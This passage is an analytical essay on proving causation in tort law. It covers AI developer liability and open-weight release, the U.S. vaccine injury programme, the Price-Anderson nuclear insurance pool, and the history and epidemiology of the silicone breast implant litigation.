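Companies can also shape the research that does get done. In *When a Corporation's Deliberate Ignorance Causes Harm* (2024), Wagner describes a "playbook" of strategies companies have used to manipulate the scientific record on their products, letting many of them delay or reduce their liability.

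In *Eliminating General Causation* (1997), the evidence scholar Margaret Berger proposed that courts stop requiring plaintiffs to prove general causation in such cases and instead base liability on the company's failure to test its product and share what it knew. The obvious objection is that a company can behave badly and still sell a harmless product. *Learning the Wrong Lessons from 'An American Tragedy'* (Bernstein 2005) criticises a later proposal by Berger and Aaron Twerski to let patients who cannot prove that a drug injured them recover damages for losing the chance to make an informed choice. Berger and Twerski drew on the litigation over Bendectin, a morning sickness drug that its manufacturer withdrew in 1983 in the face of lawsuits, although studies never established that it caused birth defects.

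This puts the critics of tort law at odds with one another. Huber and Bernstein want courts to demand better science before they find causation. But the more scientific evidence a plaintiff needs, the more a company gains by not producing any. Even perfectly accurate juries would not solve this problem, because they would rightly reject a claim without evidence.

Ramakrishnan thinks the incentive not to look for harm may be stronger for AI developers than for most manufacturers. A record of careful testing can help a developer show that it took reasonable care, but it can also help plaintiffs prove causation and show that the developer knew of the danger, which can expose it to punitive damages. Regulators can order makers of cars and chemicals to run tests or disclose information. AI developers have faced much less regulation of this kind, although California and New York now require the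 largest ones to adopt safety protocols and report serious incidents. Ramakrishnan suggests that legislatures could impose extra damages on developers that failed to look for the harm they caused, but he doubts that this would fully offset the incentive.

Lawsuits also bring evidence to light. Ramakrishnan cites research finding that plaintiffs' lawyers helped start car recalls, and several studies in which harm to a company's reputation deterred it more than court-awarded damages did. The family of Adam Raine, a teenager who died by suicide, alleges that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety evaluation into one week. OpenAI says it tested the model thoroughly. If plaintiffs can uncover such details, a lawsuit may do some good even if the verdict is erratic. But plaintiffs can only uncover records that exist, so a lawsuit does little about research that a company never did.

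Wagner's 80% figure does not show how much of the ignorance is due to liability. Some of it may exist because testing is expensive and customers rarely reward it. Her claim would be weaker if companies that faced more lawsuits then tested more and published more of their findings without a regulator requiring it.

### Open-weight models and missing logs

A developer's choice of how to release a model can also make evidence scarce. A developer that runs the model on its own servers can log what users ask for, but if it publishes the model's weights (the numbers that determine how the model behaves), anyone can run a copy privately and the developer has no logs of that use. Ramakrishnan points out that the victims of a cyberattack would find it harder to prove which model the attacker used. Open release also makes misuse more likely, so the causation requirement can reduce a developer's liability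 for making the more dangerous choice.

The table gives invented figures for a developer choosing between hosting a model and publishing its weights. Each attack does $10 million of harm. A jury applying negligence would find the developer careless in half the traceable cases if it hosted the model, and in all of them if it published the weights.

| | Hosted model | Open weights |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks a year | 10 | 30 |
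| Total harm | $100 million | $300 million |
| Attacks that victims can trace to the model | 8 | 3 |
| Damages under strict liability | $80 million | $30 million |
| Damages under negligence | $40 million | $30 million |

Publishing the weights triples the harm but lowers the damages under either rule. Ramakrishnan argues that negligence at least discourages open release, because a jury may consider it careless. In the table, negligence narrows the difference in damages between hosting and open release from $50 million to $10 million. If victims could trace five of the 30 attacks instead of three, open release would cost the developer $50 million under either rule, and hosting would be cheaper under negligence but not under strict liability. Negligence therefore makes hosting the cheaper choice only if victims can trace enough of the attacks.

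Developers also have reasons to publish weights that are unrelated to lawsuits, and publishing has benefits, such as letting outside researchers study the model. The argument would fail if investigators could usually identify the model from an attacker's computer or accounts, or if developers' release decisions did not change as their exposure to lawsuits grew.

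## The case for taking causation out of ordinary trials

Some critics of juries want a legislature, a compensation fund, an insurer or a regulator to settle certain causal questions instead of juries. A milder proposal keeps the trial but lets the court appoint neutral scientists to report on the evidence. The United States already sends most vaccine claims to a special programme. It also covers nuclear accidents through an insurance pool, but courts still decide causation in those cases.

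### How the vaccine programme works

In 1986 Congress feared that lawsuits against vaccine makers would cause shortages, so it created a programme that compensates people injured by routine vaccines, whether or not anyone was at fault. A tax of 75 cents on each dose pays for the awards, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The Vaccine Injury Compensation Program and the Office of Special Masters* (2026). The tax rises with the number of diseases a vaccine prevents, so the combined measles, mumps and rubella vaccine carries a tax of $2.25, according to the Health Resources and Services Administration, which reviews claimants' medical records.

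People who think a vaccine injured them file a petition against the federal health secretary, not the manufacturer. A special master, one of eight court officers who work much like judges, decides each petition without a jury.

The special master can find causation in two ways. The easier one uses the Vaccine Injury Table, a regulation that lists the injuries associated with each of 16 vaccines and how soon after vaccination each injury must begin. If the petitioner's injury is on the table and began in time, the special master must presume that the vaccine caused it. The government must then pay unless it proves that something else caused the injury, as special master George Hastings explained in *Cedillo v. Secretary of Health and Human Services* (2009).

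The time limits make the presumption more accurate. Suppose that 365 of the people who receive a vaccine would develop a certain illness within a year anyway, or about seven a week. The vaccine causes another 63 cases, all in the first week. It then accounts for only 15% of the year's cases but 90% of those in the first week. If the table lists the illness with a one-week limit, most of the people compensated will be those the vaccine harmed, even though nobody can tell which seven of the 70 would have fallen ill anyway.

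For any other injury, the petitioner has to prove causation by a preponderance of the evidence. She needs a medical theory that connects the vaccine to the injury, a logical sequence of cause and effect, and suitable timing. An expert's opinion can be enough without published studies, and the appeals court has said that close cases should be decided in favor of the injured person. This route is much easier than a tort suit because she doesn't have to prove fault, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Vaccine Injury Compensation Program* (2026).

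An award covers medical costs, lost earnings, and pain and suffering, with a fixed $250,000 for a death and no punitive damages. The programme usually pays the petitioner's legal fees even if she loses. She can reject the award and sue the manufacturer, or withdraw and sue if the special master has not decided within 240 days. However, the law generally bars claims over unavoidable side effects. The special master's findings are not admissible in that suit, so a jury would consider causation afresh.

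The programme pays most of the people who apply. Pearlman (2025), in *Report from the Department of Justice*, counts 1,452 awards among the 1,713 petitions decided between June 2024 and November 2025, or about 85%. In 691 of the paid cases, nearly half, the government settled without conceding that the vaccine was responsible, so the 85% is not the share of injuries that vaccines caused. The programme often avoids a dispute about causation by paying without deciding whether the vaccine caused the injury.

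The federal vaccine injury compensation program has been much slower than Congress intended. Petitions filed from 1999 onwards took an average of five and a half years, or three and a half excluding autism claims, according to a 2014 government audit. In September 2025, more than 3,400 petitions were pending, over 400 for each special master.

### The autism claims

In the late 1990s and early 2000s, thousands of families filed petitions claiming that vaccines had caused their children's autism. *Ruling on Motions* (Vowell, 2015) gives estimates from 5,400 to more than 6,000. In July 2002 the special masters grouped the claims into the Omnibus Autism Proceeding. They planned to decide general causation in a few test cases and use the results to resolve the rest. The families' lawyers acknowledged that they did not yet have enough evidence and asked for time to find it, so the first hearing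 did not begin until June 2007.

The lawyers presented two theories. One was that the MMR vaccine and thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative used in other vaccines, could together cause autism. The other was that thimerosal could do so alone. Three special masters, including Vowell and Hastings, each heard one test case on each theory. According to the U.S. Court of Federal Claims' *The Autism Proceedings*, the first three cases involved 28 expert witnesses and 939 medical articles, while a typical vaccine case has about ten articles.

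The first test case concerned a girl who had a high fever about two weeks after her MMR vaccination and talked less afterwards. Doctors later diagnosed severe autism, and a laboratory in Dublin reported measles virus in a sample from her intestine. This history might well have moved a jury. Hastings concluded that the laboratory's test was unreliable and that the evidence was "overwhelmingly contrary" to the parents' main scientific claims. The three special masters rejected all six test claims in 2009 and 2010, and Vowell reports that none of them thought causation was a close question. The families lost every appeal, the last in August 2010, eight years after the proceeding began.

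This is a good answer to the complaint that courts reach opposite results on the same science, since three people decided six cases and agreed in all of them. But the evidence was heavily one-sided, and they might not have agreed on a harder question. They could also draw on many studies by researchers around the world. A special master who had to decide today whether chatbots cause psychosis would have far less research to draw on.

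### What the nuclear insurance pool settles

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 deals mainly with who pays after a nuclear accident and how much. The Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025) describes two layers of coverage. Each plant site carries $500 million of private insurance. If the damage is greater, the owners of all 95 covered reactors share the excess equally, up to about $158 million per reactor, wherever the accident happened. With a possible 5% surcharge, the two layers provide up to about $16.3 billion. The industry owes nothing beyond that, and Congress decides whether to pay more.

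After a severe release of radiation, the owners must also give up most of their legal defences, including the defence that they were not at fault. But courts still award damages, and the act does not presume that radiation caused anyone's illness, so a person who develops cancer ten years after an accident needs the same kind of evidence as any other plaintiff to prove that radiation caused it.

After the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, for example, insurers quickly advanced living expenses to families who had left the area and repaid more than 600 individuals and families for lost wages, according to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. The cause of such losses is easy to establish. The other claims took much longer to resolve, and the last lawsuits ended only in 2003. The insurers paid about $71 million in all, so the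 claims never reached the pool's upper layer.

Critics call the cap a subsidy because the industry does not pay the full cost of the worst accidents. Japan's three-reactor Fukushima disaster has cost the public more than $90 billion, while the cap for a similar American accident would be $47.8 billion. Supporters reply that victims can count on the money, whereas in ordinary litigation they might be paid more slowly or not at all.

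### Proposals for AI

A safe harbour protects a company from liability if it meets a set standard. Dean Ball, the critic of jury verdicts, describes two versions for AI in Hyperdimensional. In the first, a central regulator sets technical standards, and developers accept its authority in exchange for full protection or a firm limit on their liability. The regulator could be a government agency like the FDA or a private body like the one that oversees American securities brokers. In the second, the industry or a standards body writes best practices, and a developer that follows them is protected. A start-up with a better idea could ignore the practices and rely on its insurance.

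Under a safe harbour, a developer that has met the standard wins even when its chatbot plainly caused the injury. Otherwise, the case goes to an ordinary trial and the jury decides causation. Weil's complaint about negligence applies more strongly here, since a protected developer has little financial reason to do better than the standard. Ball worries instead that courts would gradually weaken the protection, as he thinks they have weakened other limits on liability.

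Ball's own proposal relies on contracts. When a business wanted to use an AI agent, its AI system would negotiate terms with the developer's AI system. The developer might promise a florist generous compensation for mistakes but offer a hospital much less, because a hospital's use is riskier. Legislators could set minimum terms, and automated adjudicators or ordinary courts could settle disputes. In return, developers would get protection from tort suits.

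One of Ball's readers objected that the hard cases involve injured strangers, who have no contract with the developer. Ball had already proposed that the contracts could include compensation for outsiders. That would help a stranger whose bank account had been emptied, but someone would still have to decide whether an agent did it. The proposal is for commercial uses, so it would do little for the family of a teenager who confided in a companion chatbot. For catastrophes, Ball would consider a collective insurance scheme like the nuclear industry's.

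A no-fault fund would go further and pay injured people without a suit against the developer. Abraham and Rabin's scheme for automated vehicles is close to this. Such a fund suits cars because it is usually obvious whether a particular car was in the crash. It could pay without anyone having to decide whether better software would have braked sooner, so most cases would no longer involve breach causation. A fund for chatbot injuries would also avoid breach causation, but it would still need a way to decide which illnesses to pay for.

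Ramakrishnan wants regulation to apply before a model is released, with liability continuing alongside it. In a 2024 newspaper article, he wrote that detailed regulation might be premature because highly dangerous capabilities had not yet appeared, but he now writes that they are emerging. He adds that liability can make a company in trouble more reckless. A developer that has caused a disaster and will go bankrupt once the victims win in court has little left to lose, so it may rush out a riskier model in the hope of earning enough to survive.

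He would therefore require developers to investigate and reduce their models' risks, and give government officials or independent private experts the power to check that they do. Such a regulator would not have to decide why a particular person fell ill, but it would have to predict what a model might do to people in general, often before anyone has been hurt, and its evidence may be no better than a jury's. Ball's view is fairly similar. In a 2025 paper, he and Ramakrishnan set out options ranging from requiring developers to disclose their safety testing to supervision as intensive as that of nuclear power.

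Recent legislation has mostly stayed within tort law. Ramakrishnan reports that state and federal legislatures have begun to consider and pass laws that change AI developers' liability, mainly in response to harms such as suicides linked to chatbots. The Rhode Island bill and the Future of Life Institute's model bill would also leave causation to the courts.

### Whether a table could work without settled science

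The vaccine table depends on years of research, and nobody could write a reliable one for chatbots yet. In the earlier example, a chatbot has a relative risk of 1.2, and 1,200 users develop a disorder each year, 200 of them because of the chatbot. If the disorder is on the table and each award is $100,000, the fund pays $120 million for $20 million of harm. If the disorder is not on the table and users cannot prove their cases individually, the fund pays nothing.

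Time limits would help less than they do with vaccines. A vaccination happens on a known day, whereas a person may talk to a chatbot every night for a year before becoming ill.

Supporters could reply that a jury has no better science than a fund does, and that a table can start with narrow entries. One entry might create a presumption that a chatbot contributed to a suicide attempt if it had encouraged the user to attempt suicide in the previous three days. The developer's logs would show what the chatbot said and when. Courts could adopt a similar presumption, but a table would apply the same rule to every claim. Officials could also add entries as the research improved, as the health secretary did in 2017 for shoulder injuries from vaccination.

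That reply is persuasive for the clearest cases. But depression or an eating disorder that follows months of ordinary conversation would still not be listed in the table, and juries most need help with those cases.

### Who pays, and who writes the rules

A fund can also weaken companies' incentive to take care. Suppose ten chatbot companies pay equal shares into a fund that awards $1 million per injury. One of them could prevent 60 injuries a year with a $10 million safeguard. The safeguard would save the fund $60 million, but the company's share would be only $6 million, so it would lose money by installing it. If its fee depended on its own claims, it would save the full $60 million.

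The vaccine tax has this weakness, since it depends on how many diseases a vaccine prevents and not on how many people it injures. A fund could charge riskier companies more, as car insurers do with riskier drivers, but it would then have to know which company's product caused the injuries. That is easier than a jury's task, because the fund can work with injury rates and doesn't need the right answer for each person. It would still have to separate the harm a chatbot does from the poor health of the people who choose to use it.

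Another reply is that a fund can leave safety to a regulator. The FDA reviews vaccines before anyone can sell them, so the compensation programme does not have to deter carelessness by itself. The United States has no such regulator for AI. If Congress created a fund and a liability shield without such a regulator, it would remove the main control on developers and put little in its place.

Industry or a political movement may capture the regulators. The health secretary defends against vaccine injury claims and also controls the table. In January 2021 the department issued a rule removing shoulder injuries from the table, then rescinded the rule. In October 2026 the current secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., a longtime anti-vaccine activist, began an initiative on vaccine injuries, as Aboulenein reports in *Health Secretary Kennedy launches push on vaccine injuries*. The Congressional Research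 Service notes press speculation that he may try to add autism to the table. If he succeeded, the law would presume a causal link that three special masters had rejected after hearing the evidence.

An AI regulator might favor the companies that build the models, because so many of the people who understand the models have worked for those companies. A jury is harder to capture, since it hears one case and disbands.

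Procedure offers some protection. The secretary can change the table only by formal regulation, which opponents can challenge in court. Claimants who distrust the programme can also leave it and sue, but this brings back the trials the programme was meant to replace. In 2022 hundreds of people who had filed petitions over Gardasil, a vaccine against human papillomavirus, sued its maker, Merck, in cases coordinated before a single federal judge. Most had first gone through the programme or withdrawn from it. One lawyer had filed and withdrawn about 320 petitions. The chief special master refused to pay his fees in one of them because the claim had no reasonable basis, and noted that the lawyer had filed it only as a formality before suing.

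## What happened in the breast implant litigation

Critics who think courts judge causation badly often point to silicone breast implants. In the 1990s hundreds of thousands of American women made claims against the manufacturers, many for connective tissue diseases such as lupus, scleroderma and rheumatoid arthritis. The companies had already agreed to pay billions of dollars when researchers published the first good studies, which found no convincing evidence of a link with these diseases. But implants did injure women in other ways, which nobody disputed, and the manufacturers had hardly tested their products.

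### Verdicts before the studies

Manufacturers began selling silicone implants in the early 1960s. The FDA gained authority over medical devices in 1976 but let implants stay on the market, and it did not order manufacturers to submit safety data until 1988. The science and law scholar Jasanoff thinks the agency reviewed implants without much conviction in the 1980s (*Expert Games in Silicone Gel Breast Implant Litigation*).

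In an early suit, in 1977, Dow Corning, the largest manufacturer, paid $170,000 to a woman whose implants had ruptured, according to the *Chronology of Silicone Breast Implants* by Frontline, an American documentary series. In 1984 a San Francisco jury awarded Maria Stern $211,000 in compensation and $1.5 million in punitive damages on a new kind of claim, that her implants had caused disease elsewhere in her body. Her lawyer, Dan Bolton, had found internal documents in a Dow Corning storage area, and his experts had a theory of how silicone might disturb the immune system. Nobody had yet done a good study comparing how often women with and without implants developed these diseases.

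Bolton used the same documents in the case of Mariann Hopkins, who received implants in 1976 after breast surgery. A doctor diagnosed her with mixed connective tissue disease in 1979, and in 1986 her surgeon discovered that the implants had ruptured. In December 1991 a jury awarded her $840,000 in compensation and $6.5 million in punitive damages, the largest award in the four implant trials up to then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *$7.3 Million Awarded in Lawsuit Over Dow Corning Breast Implants*.

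In *Hopkins v. Dow Corning Corp*, the appeals judge Hug (1994) described the evidence against the company. Dow Corning gave a task force less than five months to bring the implant to market. It told salesmen to wash their samples with soap and water because silicone seeped out and made them oily. Its longest study of possible health effects lasted 80 days. In a separate study of four dogs, the implants seemed fine after six months, but after two years the surrounding inflammation showed an immune reaction. The company published the study years later and left out the bad results.

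This was strong evidence of misconduct, and the jury found fraud as well as a defective product. But it was weak evidence that silicone had caused Hopkins's disease, because inflammation in four dogs does not show how often implants make women ill. The appeals court upheld the award and the trial judge's decision to let her experts testify about causation. The US Supreme Court declined to hear the case, as The Gray Sheet's *In Brief* reported.

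Hopkins could not have waited for better science. California gave her one year to sue from when she suspected that someone's wrongdoing had injured her. Her mother told her of a possible link in December 1987, and she sued in December 1988, more than five years before the first large study appeared. *Courting Reliable Science* (Monastersky, 1998) reports that asbestos suits in the 1970s followed research from the 1960s, but that suits in later mass litigation often came before the research. Lawyers also had a financial reason to file early, because the first to file had the best chance of joining the committee that ran the coordinated cases, which was very lucrative work.

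### The 1992 restriction and the flood of suits

In January 1992 the FDA's commissioner, David Kessler, asked manufacturers to stop selling implants while his advisers reviewed new information, including documents from the lawsuits. The advisers concluded that nobody had established a link between implants and immune disease. In April Kessler allowed implants again, but only for breast reconstruction and only for women who joined a study. Angell (1996) points out in *Science on Trial* that Kessler said the manufacturers had failed to prove implants safe, not that the FDA had found them dangerous. Many women found this hard to believe because they could not see why the agency would act so drastically without evidence of danger.

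The table sets Frontline's running count of suits against Dow Corning beside the research available at the time.

| End of year | Suits filed against Dow Corning so far | Research on implants and disease |
|---|---|---|
| 1991 | 137 | Mostly reports on individual patients |
| 1992 | 3,558 | Two studies find no substantial increase in breast cancer |
| 1993 | 12,359 | A small study of breast cancer patients finds one case of rheumatic disease among those with implants and one among those without |
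| 1994 | 19,092 | The Mayo Clinic study finds no increase in connective tissue disease |

The number of suits rose 26-fold in 1992 without any new evidence that implants caused connective tissue disease. That December a Houston jury ordered Bristol-Myers Squibb to pay Pamela Johnson $25 million, including $20 million in punitive damages. She had a ruptured implant and complained of fatigue, headaches, dizziness and aching muscles and joints. Frontline reports that expert witnesses and lawyers admitted her symptoms amounted to "a bad flu".

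According to the American Medical Association (2010), which had opposed a ban on implants, Johnson's lawyer asked jurors to hold the manufacturer liable unless it could prove it had known its implants were safe. This wrongly put the burden of proof on the manufacturer. Without good studies, the side that has to prove its case will usually lose, so the lawyer's request may have mattered more than anything the experts said.

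Plaintiffs' lawyers also influenced who received a diagnosis. One doctor treated more than 4,700 women with implants and concluded that silicone had harmed 93% of them. Lawyers had referred over 90% of the women to him. Such a doctor can truthfully tell a jury that he has seen thousands of similar patients, but he cannot tell from them how many women with implants stay well.

### How many women would have fallen ill anyway

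Angell uses simple arithmetic to show why thousands of sick women do not prove that implants cause disease. There were roughly 100 million adult women in the United States. About 1% had implants, and about 1% had a connective tissue disease. If the two were unrelated, 1% of the million women with implants would also have the disease:

100,000,000 × 1% × 1% = 10,000 women

If implants doubled the risk of serious illness, 20,000 women with implants would be ill instead of 10,000. In either case, a lawyer could find thousands of seriously ill women with implants, and a jury hearing about one of them could not tell which total was correct. Only a comparison with women without implants could show whether implants raised the risk.

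Angell's figure includes women who were already ill when they received their implants, so the implants could not have caused their illness. Counting only new cases each year avoids this problem. Janowsky, Kupper and Hulka (2000), in *The Relation Between Silicone Breast Implants and the Risk of Connective-Tissue Diseases*, give rates for five of these diseases that add up to about 4,450 new cases a year among 10 million women. At that rate, about 445 of every million women with implants would fall ill each year by coincidence, or about 4,450 over ten years.

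The same arithmetic applies to chatbots. In the earlier example of ten million teenage users, 1,000 would develop the disorder every year even if the chatbot were harmless, and some of them would have records of long, disturbing conversations with it.

### The 1994 settlement and the bankruptcy

In March 1994 another Houston jury awarded three women $27.9 million against 3M. The same month the main manufacturers agreed to a $4.25 billion class action settlement, the largest in history at the time. Dow Corning's share was about $2 billion, and lawyers were to receive $1 billion. A woman with one of the listed conditions would receive a set sum without having to prove that implants had caused it. The list resembled the vaccine injury table but did not have comparable research to support it.

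Sam Pointer, the federal judge in charge of the coordinated cases, gave the settlement preliminary approval in April and final approval in September. The first good study came out in June, between the two approvals. *Risk of Connective-Tissue Diseases and Other Disorders After Breast Implantation* (Gabriel, 1994) used medical records from the Minnesota county where the Mayo Clinic is based. It compared all 749 women there who had received implants between 1964 and 1991 with 1,498 women of similar age who had not. Doctors had diagnosed a connective tissue disease in 5 of the women with implants and 10 of the others, the same proportion. The relative risk was 1.06 rather than 1 because the researchers had followed the women with implants for slightly less time.

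With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.34 to 2.97. The top of that range would mean a 66% probability that implants had caused a given woman's disease, which would be enough to win a lawsuit. The Mayo Clinic study was therefore good evidence against a very large risk, but a plaintiff's lawyer could fairly say it did not settle the matter.

By then the settlement was in trouble. About 440,000 women registered, and according to Angell, half of them said they were already ill. After the lawyers' share, $3.25 billion was left, or about $7,400 for each woman. Jasanoff adds that too many plaintiffs rejected the deal, including most of those in Texas, who made up almost a quarter of all litigants. Dow Corning, facing some 20,000 suits, filed for bankruptcy in May 1995, and the settlement collapsed. In November, Bristol-Myers Squibb, Baxter and 3M agreed to a new settlement that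 paid less.

### What the larger studies found

*Silicone breast implants and the risk of connective-tissue diseases and symptoms* (Sánchez-Guerrero, Colditz and colleagues, 1995) appeared a month after the bankruptcy and reported results from the Nurses' Health Study, which had followed 87,501 women for 14 years. The analysis only counted cases up to May 1990, before the television coverage, so publicity could not have affected what the nurses reported. Medical records confirmed a connective tissue disease in 516 women, only three of whom were among the 1,183 with implants. The relative risk was 0.6, with a confidence interval from 0.2 to 2.0. An estimate based on three cases is imprecise, but even at the top of that interval, an implant would be only as likely as not to have caused the disease in a woman who had both.

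The plaintiffs' best evidence was *Self-reported Breast Implants and Connective-Tissue Diseases in Female Health Professionals* (Hennekens, Lee and colleagues, 1996), which analysed questionnaires from 395,543 women, 10,830 of whom had implants. The relative risk of connective-tissue disease for women with implants was 1.24, with a confidence interval from 1.08 to 1.41, so chance was an unlikely explanation.

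Bias was a likelier explanation. The researchers mailed the questionnaires between 1992 and 1995, when implants were constantly in the news, and did not check the diagnoses against medical records. Only 24% of the women replied, and they were more than twice as likely as American women in general to have implants, so women worried about their implants may have been more willing to answer. Janowsky and colleagues note that in another study, only 20% of women who said they had rheumatoid arthritis actually had it. The increase in the health professionals study amounts to about 45 extra cases among 231, which a little over-reporting could explain.

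At the request of Congress, an Institute of Medicine committee of 13 scientists reviewed the research. Its report, *Safety of Silicone Breast Implants* (1999), covers 17 epidemiological studies, and only the one of health professionals showed a statistically significant increase in connective tissue disease. Many of the others were individually weak. A Scottish study, for example, could not have detected a relative risk below 3.2 for women who had implants after cancer, or below 16 for women who had them for cosmetic reasons. But the committee was impressed by how consistent the results were across studies, and it concluded that there was no association and no reason to fund further studies of the question.

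Janowsky and colleagues pooled the results of 20 studies in various combinations. They took some of their material from a report to Judge Pointer by a panel of scientists he had appointed. Their estimate for all definite connective tissue diseases depended on whether they included the health professionals study, which was so large that it received 80% of the weight. The table applies the formula for the probability of causation to the main results.

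| Study | Women with implants | Relative risk (95% interval) | Probability of causation at the estimate | At the top of the interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gabriel, Mayo Clinic | 749 | 1.06 (0.34–2.97) | 6% | 66% |
| Sánchez-Guerrero and colleagues, nurses | 1,183 | 0.6 (0.2–2.0) | 0% | 50% |
| Hennekens and colleagues, health professionals | 10,830 | 1.24 (1.08–1.41) | 19% | 29% |
| Janowsky and colleagues, 13 studies without the health professionals | Various | 0.80 (0.62–1.04) | 0% | 4% |
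| Janowsky and colleagues, 14 studies with them | Various | 1.14 (1.01–1.28) | 12% | 22% |

By 2000, a plaintiff with an ordinary connective tissue disease could not use the statistics to show a 50% probability that implants had caused it, even with the study most favourable to her. Implants may still have caused some cases. If the true relative risk were 1.24, a million women with implants would have 12,400 cases instead of 10,000. Implants would have caused the extra 2,400, but none of those women could have proved it from the studies alone.

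### Later trials and the return to market

Large verdicts continued for a time after the new research appeared. In October 1995 a jury in Reno, Nevada, awarded Charlotte Mahlum about $14 million against Dow Chemical, one of Dow Corning's parent companies, although Dow Chemical had cited both the Mayo Clinic and the nurses' studies. *US woman wins compensation in breast implant case* (Rutter, 1995) reports that Dow Chemical faced 13,000 more cases. Nevada's supreme court later struck out the $10 million in punitive damages but upheld the compensation. In January 1999 a federal jury in Washington awarded $10 million to a lawyer who blamed her implants for scleroderma.

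These were exceptions. Dow Corning won eight of its first 15 trials, lost six and split one. Its bankruptcy halted its cases before the nurses' study appeared, so these juries had little research to rely on, yet they did not automatically side with sick women. The results look more like chance than a strong bias against the company. By August 1997 manufacturers were winning 80% of cases, according to a *New York Times* report cited by Frontline. In 1996 a federal judge in Oregon excluded the plaintiffs' causation experts from 70 cases after hearing from neutral scientists. Juries and judges responded to the research, but only after the companies had committed billions of dollars to settlements.

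In July 1998 Dow Corning offered $3.2 billion to settle the remaining claims against it and leave bankruptcy, and the plaintiffs' representatives accepted. The FDA let silicone implants back on the general market in November 2006, more than 14 years after restricting them.

### Injuries that nobody disputed

The evidence on connective tissue disease supports the critics, but implants did injure women. The Institute of Medicine's committee concluded that the main safety problem was local complications. Implants ruptured, scar tissue around them tightened, hardened and became painful, and many women needed further operations. Some told the committee they had expected their implants to last a lifetime. The committee could not say exactly how often implants ruptured because nobody had collected reliable data.

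Manufacturers had also changed their designs many times since 1962, and the Institute of Medicine could find "little or no pretesting." Dow Corning (1995) denied that it had hidden complications before it lost in court, and pointed to its disclosures to surgeons. Angell, the manufacturers' best-known defender on the science, thinks the internal documents did not show that implants were dangerous. But she agrees that Dow Corning cared more about getting a softer implant to market than about making sure it was safe.

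The case against Dow Corning was strong on breach but weak on whether implants caused diseases such as lupus. Better testing might have led to a stronger shell and fewer ruptures, so women with ruptured implants had a good argument that the breach caused their injury. But better testing would not have prevented lupus if implants do not cause it. In *Hopkins* and similar cases, evidence of carelessness about leaks and ruptures helped plaintiffs win damages for a different injury. Ramakrishnan's suggestion that courts should relax proof of causation when the breach is clear risks the same result.

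### The lymphoma and the unexplained symptoms

In 1999 the Institute of Medicine listed textured surfaces among the changes that had improved breast implants, and it found no evidence linking implants to any particular cancer. In 2011 researchers found that implants raise the risk of a rare type of lymphoma, a cancer of the immune system, according to *Breast Implants*, from the National Center for Health Research, an advocacy group. Doctors have since tied this lymphoma to implants with a textured surface.

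The earlier studies could easily have missed a rare disease caused by implants. Suppose implants give a disease to one in 10,000 women who have them each year. The Mayo Clinic researchers followed 749 women for an average of 7.8 years, or about 5,800 years of follow-up, so they would probably not have seen a single case. *What Does the Institute of Medicine Report Say About the Safety of Silicone Breast Implants?*, a critique of the Institute's report, similarly argues that the studies included too few women with implants to detect rare connective tissue diseases.

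The lymphoma shows that researchers can be right about one disease while a product causes another that nobody has looked for. It does not show that the earlier verdicts were right, because Stern, Hopkins and Johnson did not claim to have it. Causation would be much easier to prove in court for the lymphoma. If a disease is 50 times as common among exposed people, the probability that exposure caused an exposed person's disease is 98%.

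The dispute over vaguer symptoms is harder to resolve. As studies of the recognised diseases came out, many plaintiffs instead claimed an "atypical" disease. In *Hall v. Baxter Healthcare Corp* (1996), the U.S. District Court for the District of Oregon described it as a combination drawn from hundreds of symptoms common in the general population. Angell saw this shift as a retreat "from bunker to bunker". The Institute of Medicine's committee noted that the proposed definition required the patient to have had an implant, so nobody could check whether women without implants got the disease too. One theory held that silicone broke down into silica in the body and upset the immune system, but Schachtman Law reports that the claim that silicone broke down this way proved baseless.

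Jasanoff is more sympathetic to these plaintiffs. She argues that the kind of epidemiology Angell favours works best for clearly defined diseases and is likely to miss illnesses made up of ordinary complaints. A few studies did find more of those complaints among women with implants. In the Mayo Clinic study, morning stiffness was 1.8 times as common among them. In a Dutch survey, about 20% of women with implants reported at least three months of joint pain, against 9% of other women. But the Dutch survey took place at the height of the publicity, and the Mayo Clinic team checked so many symptoms that one might differ by chance.

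Newer research has also reopened the question of whether implants cause recognised diseases. *Breast Implant-Associated Immunological Disorders* reviews a study by Watad and colleagues that compared the medical records of 24,652 women with implants with those of 98,604 similar women without them. Women with implants were 1.45 times as likely to have a diagnosis of an autoimmune or rheumatic disorder (interval 1.21 to 1.73). The review calls the association conclusive. But the study was cross-sectional. It looked at a group at one point in time, which makes it harder to show whether the implant or the illness came first. Women with implants may also be diagnosed more often because they see doctors more often. Even if implants caused the whole increase, the probability of causation would be 31%, or 42% at the top of the interval.

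*Connective Tissue and Autoimmune Diseases Associated With Postsurgical Breast Augmentation* (Gichuru, Raj and Gorantla, 2024) calls the link contentious and says that removing implants has shown promise in relieving symptoms. Experts using Hill's list consider whether a condition improves after exposure stops. But people tend to have implants removed when they feel worst, and many would have improved anyway. The Institute of Medicine was too quick to say that no more research was needed, although nothing since then shows that the juries of the 1990s were right.

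### Whom the money reached

The litigation paid many women who had suffered, but the amounts had little to do with the harm implants had caused. According to Frontline, Dow Corning's plan offered $2,000 to a woman who made no disease claim, plus $5,000 for removal surgery and $20,000 for a rupture. A woman with a disease claim would receive between $10,000 and $250,000. The largest payments were therefore for disease, although the evidence that implants caused disease was poor and the evidence that they ruptured was overwhelming. Even if the health professionals study were right, about four in five of the women with connective tissue disease would have fallen ill without implants.

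Larger payments for disease than for ruptured implants might have made sense in a programme meant to help sick people, because severe illness costs more, but they did not make sense as compensation for harm the manufacturers had done. Timing also mattered greatly. A woman who won in 1991 or 1992 could receive millions, while *Appendix to Gatza Petition* (2018) records a late claim against Dow Corning's litigation fund that failed because the plaintiff had no expert to prove causation.

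### What the lawsuits brought to light

Without the lawsuits, the public might never have seen Dow Corning's internal documents. In December 1991, Bolton gave the FDA several that it had not seen before, and Kessler asked for the moratorium the following month. This supports Sharkey's view that suits help regulators learn what to check. But a court order had sealed the evidence from Stern's case in 1984, and for seven years that order kept the documents from the FDA and from women deciding whether to have implants.

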